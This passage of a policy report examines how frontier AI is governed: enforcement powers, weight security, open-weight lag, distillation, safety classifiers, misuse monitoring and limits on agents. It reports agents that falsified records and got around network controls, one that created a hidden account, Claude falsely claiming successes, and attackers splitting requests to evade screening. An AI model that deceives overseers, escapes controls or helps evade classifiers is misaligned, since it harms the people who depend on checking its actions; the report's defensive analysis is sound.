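Some duties on developers are binding, but most of these require a company to assess risks or report events, and very few let anyone outside the company stop its work.

| Measure | Main demand on developers | Who can compel a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market |
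| EU code of practice | Voluntary detailed commitments for complying with the Act | Nobody, beyond the Commission's powers under the Act |
| California law | Publish a safety framework; report incidents and risks from internal use | No official; the state can seek fines |
| New York law, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No official; the state can seek fines |
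| Illinois audits | Let outside auditors check safety measures | An audit alone stops nothing |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Follow ten voluntary practices | The company |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls; hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Let outside experts work inside the company | The company, unless it gives them a veto |
| Companies' own pauses | None | The company |

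The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The code of practice asks companies to manage risks during those earlier stages, but only for models they intend to release. The Act and the code therefore largely don't cover a prototype that stays in the laboratory. The Commission might have had some basis for acting on the Hugging Face breach, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in it, was on sale.

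California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

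It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify. Under the law, a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury, and this one did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also qualifies, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The agents falsified records, but lawyers could argue over both conditions.

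The reporting deadlines also start too late to fix the delays in the table. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so a stricter deadline would not have helped. Acting on the June alert might have prevented the breach. For the false police tip, even a one-hour deadline would have started 72 days late. Audits could do more to reduce these delays if auditors tested whether a company's monitors work and whether its staff respond to the alerts.

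That would also be the best use of the White House accord, which the government cannot enforce. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could notice a warning that employees had explained away, and unlike METR, they would not need an invitation after each incident. They would still have to persuade the company to act.

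Companies have sometimes paused work on their models without being ordered to. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its network controls, OpenAI paused most remaining work in which its most capable models use tools. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

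These pauses delayed the companies' work, so they are better evidence of willingness to pause than a pledge. But they came only after incidents had happened, and a company under more commercial pressure could decide not to pause. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and its new policy would not require a pause if the company lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI, even though it has an interest in resuming.

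## Model weights: theft, release and copying

Pausing a dangerous model stops its use only if nobody else has the weights. The weights are a choke point while they stay on the developer's own servers, because that one company controls them, chooses the machines the model runs on, and can refuse anyone access. Once a copy gets out, the developer loses this control and, as with a published model, cannot recall the copy or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. The weights of a model the size of GLM-5.4 are a 375-gigabyte file, which takes 50 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

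A model's weights are also cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Others can obtain a model's abilities by stealing its weights, by downloading them if the developer releases them openly, or by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

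### Theft

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It also described five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level adds to the measures of the one below it and is meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
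| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
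| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on an isolated network, except in production; eight independent layers |

Strong protection against one method doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so a company may guard its main servers well and still lose the weights from a forgotten copy. The experts largely agreed on the measures for the two lowest levels and disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

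Model weights are harder to steal because the files are large. If hardware limits the data leaving a site to one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to get out, compared with less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second. One megabyte per second is enough for about 250,000 tokens of text each second, so a limit need not prevent a chatbot from operating. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others said they would fail and would badly hamper lawful use.

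Developers have not said publicly which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. They describe their security in their own terms. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3 without protection against some employees. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends SL2 for models that could help with weapons or hacking, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations do not show what security the company has built, and outsiders have no way to check.

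RAND's attacker categories also reflect what attackers could do in 2024. A crime syndicate using an AI model that is good at hacking may now be able to carry out operations that RAND expected only from states, so measures that met SL3 then may no longer stop criminals. An AI agent working inside a developer's network raises a similar problem because it resembles an insider. Restricting access and limiting outgoing data would hinder an agent that tried to copy its own weights, as long as it couldn't change those controls.

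A thief may not need a model's weights if they can steal the methods used to develop it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal these methods, and an employee could pass some of the methods on in a brief conversation. But anyone who steals only the methods still has to get the chips to train a model.

### How far open models lag

Guarding a model's weights stops being useful once someone publishes an equally capable model. Researchers measure how long that takes by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, some based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from the institute's own hacking tests.

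| Ability | Open-weight models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General | Leading models up to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
| General | Leading models from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

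AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also ran a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model from the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. A full-length run cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

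Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI did not predict in its comparison when open models would match them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in joint tests by the British and American institutes but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

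During the lag, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for this reason. Open developers can also help. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.AI warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August.

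The repair then has to reach users. Suppose the lag is six months, and defenders need one month to get access and two to find and fix a flaw. A hospital that takes four months to install the update will be exposed for a month. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because they can find the flaw by studying the corrected code. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Faster updates would therefore help some defenders more than a longer lag would.

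The same months help less against biological weapons, because defenders can't protect a population as quickly as they can update software. The hardware barrier is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year, so a group willing to wait might not need to rent a server.

### Distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so per-account limits would have caught little. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says Anthropic reported more industrial-scale attempts in October. Anthropic competes with the companies it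 accused, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records. US officials have made similar accusations, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction companies found guilty.

Developers can best resist distillation at the service, because the copier has to send its requests there. They can withhold the model's full reasoning, which teaches a student model more than the answer alone. They can also look for groups of accounts that send similar requests or share a payment method. According to Zhou, Anthropic's October changes separate its older models from its newer ones and stop users from editing the conversation history, which is a way to draw out the reasoning.

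These measures can slow copying but not end it, because paying customers have to see the answers. A few thousand examples may be enough to transfer a narrow skill, and no service would detect so few. Copying broad ability takes far more examples, and the defences seem to have had some effect there. Better protection at American companies was one reason for the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model.

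Distillation may also transfer dangerous skills less well than harmless ones, which The Decoder suggests as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because a student model learns only from the answers its teacher gives, and American services block many requests for attack code. If the explanation is right, a filter that blocks misuse also keeps some dangerous skills out of open models distilled from the filtered service. Keeping a model such as Mythos Preview off the open market has the same effect.

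### Making open weights safer

Once a developer publishes weights, any protection has to be built into them and survive attempts by others to retrain the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests holds up poorly against retraining, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

The most thorough public experiment on filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small language model to decide which of those to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the total computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological threats and did as well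 on unrelated subjects as the models trained on ordinary data.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after training, had mostly failed within a few dozen steps.

These results call for caution, partly because the models were less than a hundredth the size of a leading open model, and a larger model may piece together what the filter removed. The retraining came to only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or nine hours on one H100, so a well-funded group could do much more of it. Its main difficulty would be finding the text to train on. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, though this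 matters less if the information is hard to get.

A 2025 filtering experiment by Anthropic had a smaller effect. It cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction by a third, without noticeably harming its other abilities.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights to withstand them. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model protected this way withstood thousands of retraining steps. Qi and colleagues soon found that the protection could fail after small changes to the test. A developer that relies on one successful test may therefore publish a model that fails another, and it cannot recall the weights once they are published.

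Developers can test how dangerous a model could become before they release its weights. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than the company's closed o3 model, and OpenAI released the models. Such a test can underestimate the danger if the company doesn't try hard enough, or if better training methods appear later.

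Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. Chinese developers are nevertheless trying to reduce their models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is unclear whether those cuts would survive retraining.

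### The dispute over open release

Open weights let outsiders study a model directly, and AISI relies on them for some of its safety research. A hospital or bank can run the model without sending data to anyone, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it. Open weights also help defenders. When commercial services refused to analyse the July attack, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

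The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without filters. It is weaker evidence for publishing every model, since a closed service could have given a verified victim the same help. Attackers also use open models. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, though this doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

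The argument about power is harder to answer. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the US government to take control of access to the most capable systems because officials will not accept a company's assurance that misuse is merely unlikely. He notes that the government has already stopped Anthropic from widening access to a restricted model and temporarily used export controls to take another off the market. If these decisions move to intelligence agencies, outsiders may no longer be able to question them. Leicht would accept much more misuse in exchange for wider access, but he thinks advocates of open release will lose if they dismiss the security risks. He suggests that they fund research into permanently removing dangerous abilities from models.

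Open weights spread power less than this argument implies. Running a model at scale takes chips, and a company with a million of them can run a better model far more often than its users can run an open one. Release does guarantee that people who have a somewhat older model can keep it.

Withholding weights is a badly targeted restriction, in Anderljung and Hazell's sense, because it denies the model to every lawful user along with the few dangerous ones. It is justified only when the possible harm is very large and later barriers are weak. Help with a biological weapon could meet that standard well before help with hacking does. For hacking, delaying release by several months may provide much of the benefit of withholding the weights, as long as defenders use the time.

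### What Washington and Beijing are doing

US policy reviews closed models more closely than open ones. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. The testing framework that followed in August is voluntary and exempts American open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) first reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), open models might face review later if their abilities jump. The exemption is easy to defend while open models lag behind closed ones, but if a dangerous model is released, its developer can withdraw it only if it is closed.

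The Trump administration has not restricted Chinese open models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a proposal to make companies such as Airbnb disclose that they use them. That might reduce American dependence on Chinese developers, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading the same models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if they apply at the right choke points.

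Others want American companies to release more models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law in return for publishing capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The schedule would let defenders plan around the lag. But the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe to publish, a range the institute itself calls narrow.

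Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing has more influence over open release than Washington does. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both open source and "controllability". Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

A draft rule of 16 October would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters already have to register transfers while the government considers the final text. The thresholds for advanced models include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A 750-billion-parameter model such as GLM-5.4 is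 well under the parameter threshold, so it would qualify only on its training compute or its ranking. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* suggests that whether the rule applies would also depend on whether the developer had trained the model on "important" Chinese data.

The draft leaves a lot of room for open release. It exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

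Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, which goes further than the draft requires. If other Chinese developers do the same, that could increase the lag more than any American measure has so far, though people will keep using the models they have already downloaded.

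## Online services: access, screening and monitoring

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, people can use it only through an online service. The company running the service can inspect every request and refuse any of them. It does this in several steps, each using different evidence.

| Step | What the company can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Contact details, payment method, sometimes an identity document | Stolen accounts and front companies |
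| Tiered access | Employer and stated purpose | What an approved user does later |
| Classifiers | The content of a request and its reply | Harmless-looking pieces of a larger plan |
| Review across accounts | Timing, volume and links between requests | Activity spread over a long time or several providers |
| Suspension | Accounts it has linked to the attacker | New accounts, and access the attacker already has to victims' systems |
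| Reports to others | Whatever its own investigation found | Cases that nobody flagged |

### Accounts and vetted users

Account checks help a company recognise someone it has already banned, but they reveal little about a new customer's intentions. They also don't detect someone using a customer's stolen credentials. Business customers usually connect through an API key, which works like a password for software, so anyone who has the key looks like the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole keys to AI services from companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Stricter identity checks on the key's owner would not have stopped them.

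Because a request from security staff can look the same as one from a criminal, some companies block risky requests by default and relax the block for users they have vetted. Anthropic does this for hacking requests through its Cyber Verification Program. According to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer's complaint, applicants have to submit an identity document, wait several working days and give up any exemption from data retention, and may still be rejected. The engineer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for weaknesses in his own product, and it found one before the safeguards stopped the work.

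A wait of several days is worst for someone already under attack. In October 2026, the Russian news site 72news relayed an Axios report about a break-in at OpenCode, an open-source coding platform. The attackers took its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services and kept up the attack for two days. AI models helped OpenCode investigate at first, but refused once its staff tried to upload code that might be malicious. OpenCode had to join a less restricted OpenAI programme to continue. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the handicap that safeguards impose on defenders. An organisation can avoid the wait by getting approval in advance, although a small one may not think to do so.

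Developers face the same choice in biology. Anthropic has added stronger limits on research that could also help people make weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Vetting can establish that an applicant works at a real laboratory, but not what the applicant intends. Approved accounts are also more valuable to steal, which is a reason to monitor them more closely than others. The complaints about vetting are evidence of the burden on lawful users, but not of how many attackers it stops, since attackers have no reason to complain in public.

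### Safety classifiers

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that scores text for signs of harm. It can read the request before the main model answers, or read the answer as the main model writes it and cut it off. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a pair of classifiers to do both. The pair stopped about 95% of a set of artificially generated attacks. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or 19 in the sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

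Attackers found ways to scatter a request through harmless text, or to have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. To counter this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, roughly half the rate for the older design (13 in 695,000). But the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

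The researchers, who work at Anthropic, then made it cheaper. A quick first screen reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a slower and more accurate second screen. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went to the second screen. In the final version, the first screen is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds very little work. The whole system uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier. Combining this with the 2025 figure gives a rough estimate of the added cost:

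$$\frac{23.7\% \times 1.5}{40} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The estimate is rough because the two papers used different models.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Stopped about 95% of artificial attacks | In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got full answers to all eight forbidden questions |
| Ordinary use refused | 0.38% of conversations | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | Roughly 1% |

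The 0.05% comes from a trial in which the system watched real traffic without blocking any of it. Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by how often testers found a serious weakness, so their results do not show what share of real attacks the system would catch. Experts outside the paid testing programme found a method that defeated an earlier two-stage version across the forbidden questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

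Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. One of the attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. A successful attacker may therefore be getting help from what is in effect a weaker model, though the gap between the two scores suggests that some attacks reduce performance much less than others.

Both systems cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hacking is probably harder to screen for, because so many lawful requests resemble criminal ones. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reported that AI tools had refused to help people study the software in their own devices, and that one person claimed OpenAI had banned his account for examining Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks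 largely accidental and said the company was fixing them. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into similar restrictions, has used an open-weight model to examine a gas monitor.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1,000 of every 100 million conversations are malicious. A first screen catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second screen checks only the flagged conversations. It catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

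| | Malicious | Lawful | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first screen | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

After the first screen, fewer than one flag in 100 is real. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take a person about 16,800 hours. The second screen would reduce that to about 310 hours, and nearly half of the remaining flags would be real. But it would also miss another 95 cases, for a total of 145.

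The second screen will probably do worse than this in practice. Lawful conversations reach it only if they look suspicious, as a chemistry student's questions about poisons might, so it may wrongly flag them too. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, 10,000 false flags would remain and only about 8% of the final flags would be real.

The result also depends on how rare the misuse is. If only ten of the 100 million conversations came from people seeking a biological weapon, both screens together would flag about nine of them and 1,000 lawful ones, so more than 99% of the flags would be false. A company cannot calculate this share in advance, because it doesn't know how many malicious users it has.

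A company can accept more false alarms when the consequences of a flag are mild. The 0.05% rate reported by Cunningham and colleagues would mean 50,000 flags in 100 million conversations if each conversation counted once. That is tolerable if the user loses an answer and can rephrase the question, but would be unacceptable if each flag led to a ban or a call to the police. Automatic screens are therefore best suited to blocking answers and choosing cases for review, while heavier penalties need more evidence.

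### The GTG-1002 campaign

Some of that evidence comes from looking at many requests together. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

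The sustained activity eventually exposed the group. At its busiest, the group made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities.

The group had targeted about 30 organisations, broken into a handful of them and stolen data. There were signs that it had also handed lasting access to other teams. Anthropic did not say how long the campaign had run before it noticed, or how many of the break-ins happened during the ten days.

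Monitoring probably spared some later victims but came too late for the first ones. In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and the operator needed at most ten minutes to approve the attack. In another, it spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database. At that pace, a victim could lose its data within a day. Claude did slow the attackers by falsely claiming successes, such as stolen passwords that did not work, because people then had to check its results.

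This account comes from the company whose product the attackers used. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that nobody could verify the claims in a later Anthropic misuse report. The complaint has some merit for the 2025 report, which contained no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records. The September 2026 report included some. In its account of a Russian espionage group, it also noted that Microsoft had described the same method of delivering malware two months earlier.

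By 2026, the method had spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Only one case in the September report, a case of distillation, involved the company's most capable models. Stronger safeguards may explain this, or the company may have failed to detect other misuse of those models.

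### After a ban

A ban stops the attacker from using that account, but it does not remove the attacker from a victim's network or cancel stolen passwords. The attacker can also try to open a new account or move to another provider. Some victims have only hours to respond. In one break-in that Anthropic described in September 2026, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A quick warning helps an organisation in that position more than the ban does.

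US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for manual review, even if it has agreed to store nothing else for that customer. Anthropic says it shares intelligence on the cases in its misuse reports with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the company. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that sharing them may also break its privacy promises to business customers.

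### Limiting what an agent can do

Screening and bans deal mainly with users, but an agent can also cause harm when its user is honest, and no test can yet reliably establish what it will try to do. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about which abilities and tendencies would lead to loss of control, how strong these would have to be, and how they combine. They therefore propose limits on three things outside the model.

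An agent's *deployment context* is its job and the setting in which it works. Scanning old documents for an army is very different from helping to choose its targets. The context is high-stakes if a failure would do severe harm and could spread faster than people could respond. Examples include critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. The researchers would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

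An agent's *affordances* are the tools and opportunities its environment provides, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. An operator should ask whether the task needs each one, then consider everything the agent could do with it. For example, an agent that can open cloud accounts and manage passwords could give itself more computing power or wider access.

*Permissions* determine which actions the agent may take with those tools. Security engineers already follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. The table applies all three to an invented agent that handles a hospital's invoices.

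| Part | Question | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | What else could fail if the agent fails? | It works in the accounts office, with no connection to medical systems |
| Affordances | What could it do with each tool? | It can read invoices and prepare payments, but cannot browse the web or create accounts |
| Permissions | What may it do without asking? | It may pay known suppliers up to $1,000; a person approves anything else |

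These limits work the same way whether the agent is making a mistake, following instructions hidden in an invoice or pursuing an aim of its own. The coding agent that caused the 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services could not have deleted the live environment if it had lacked permission to do so.

The framework depends on the operator knowing what the agent can reach. OpenAI did not intend its test agents to have a message board or a route to the internet, but they found both. A list of approved tools would not have included either one, so operators also have to test the barriers. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to give them more access. They also expect commercial and strategic pressure to erode the limits over time, because an agent that can do more without asking is more useful. They recommend reviewing the limits at set intervals and whenever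 the risk changes.

### Agent identity and revoking access

An agent that works through an employee's login can do anything the employee can. Other services cannot tell the two apart, and cutting off the agent locks out the employee as well. A company can instead give each agent its own credential, which records the person responsible, lists the permitted actions and expires after a short time. If the agent misbehaves, the company can revoke that credential without interrupting anyone else's work. ExecutiveGov reported that participants at the NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted better management of such non-human identities.

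Revoking a credential may not take effect immediately, because some services accept it until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. If a credential lasts an hour and the agent makes three requests a second, the agent could make up to 10,800 more requests after the company revokes it. A five-minute credential would cut that to 900. Revocation also fails if the agent has already obtained another way in. In Anthropic's example of the database theft, Claude created a hidden user account before it copied the data, so revoking the original password would not have locked it out.

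Companies do not yet share a standard for identifying AI agents. Rao and colleagues mention a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an app use part of someone's account without their password, to cover agents. They note that even an identifier containing no personal details could reveal who is using an agent if someone combined it with the times and details of the agent's actions.

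### Obstacles to monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for CAISI, part of NIST. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report collects opinions and published findings but does not measure how well any company monitors its systems.

Participants said they lacked trusted standards for what to measure and were unsure what to do when monitoring detected something unusual. Developers also depend on the companies that deploy their models to monitor use and share what they find. Employers cannot monitor employees' use of AI through personal accounts.

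People also cannot review activity as fast as agents produce it. Another model can review it fast enough, but the two models may share a weakness. Competition gives companies a further reason to release systems before monitoring is ready. The workshops took place before the 2026 incidents, so developers may have improved their own monitoring since then, but companies still depend heavily on contracts and goodwill to share information with each other.

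### Privacy

To look for patterns, a provider has to keep conversations, at least for a while. Many business customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider deletes their requests and the model's answers after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* explains that the company's safety checks under these agreements examined each interaction separately. A campaign like GTG-1002, which was divided into innocent-looking jobs, could pass such checks.

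In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. Many customers such as banks, hospitals and law firms found this difficult to accept because they handle information that outsiders are not allowed to see. The objection also applies to individuals, who tell chatbots about their health, relationships and legal troubles. A company that stores these conversations could leak them, read them or be forced to give them to a government.

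False alarms make the intrusion worse. In the earlier example, reviewers who read everything the first screen flagged would read about 100,000 lawful conversations to find 950 malicious ones. The second screen reduces the number of lawful conversations they read to 1,000, so better screening also protects privacy. Companies can limit the intrusion further by searching only for a few serious harms and deleting unflagged conversations quickly.

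The two companies offered business customers similar compromises. OpenAI previewed a system in August that looks for patterns across interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted at the time that outsiders could not yet verify the claim that no employee reads the content.

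Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the conversations under its own encryption keys. Automated monitoring looks for signs of hacking, biological weapons work and stolen credentials, and sends any flags to the customer's staff. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* reports that the system opened for public testing on 23 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how far back the monitoring looks. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether an attacker could avoid detection by working slowly.

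Individuals get less from these compromises. OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Anthropic's most capable models. Companies with the most bargaining power have won the strongest privacy protections, although their agents may have access to far more sensitive systems than an individual's chatbot does.

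Anthropic's arrangement works well when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen its key or one of its agents has misbehaved. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because a front company that qualified for the system would review the warnings about its own misuse. Anthropic would still receive the type of harm and the status of each case, and could suspend a customer that kept triggering serious warnings and never explained them, but it would have to do so without seeing the conversations.

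## Steps after the model: materials, money and infrastructure

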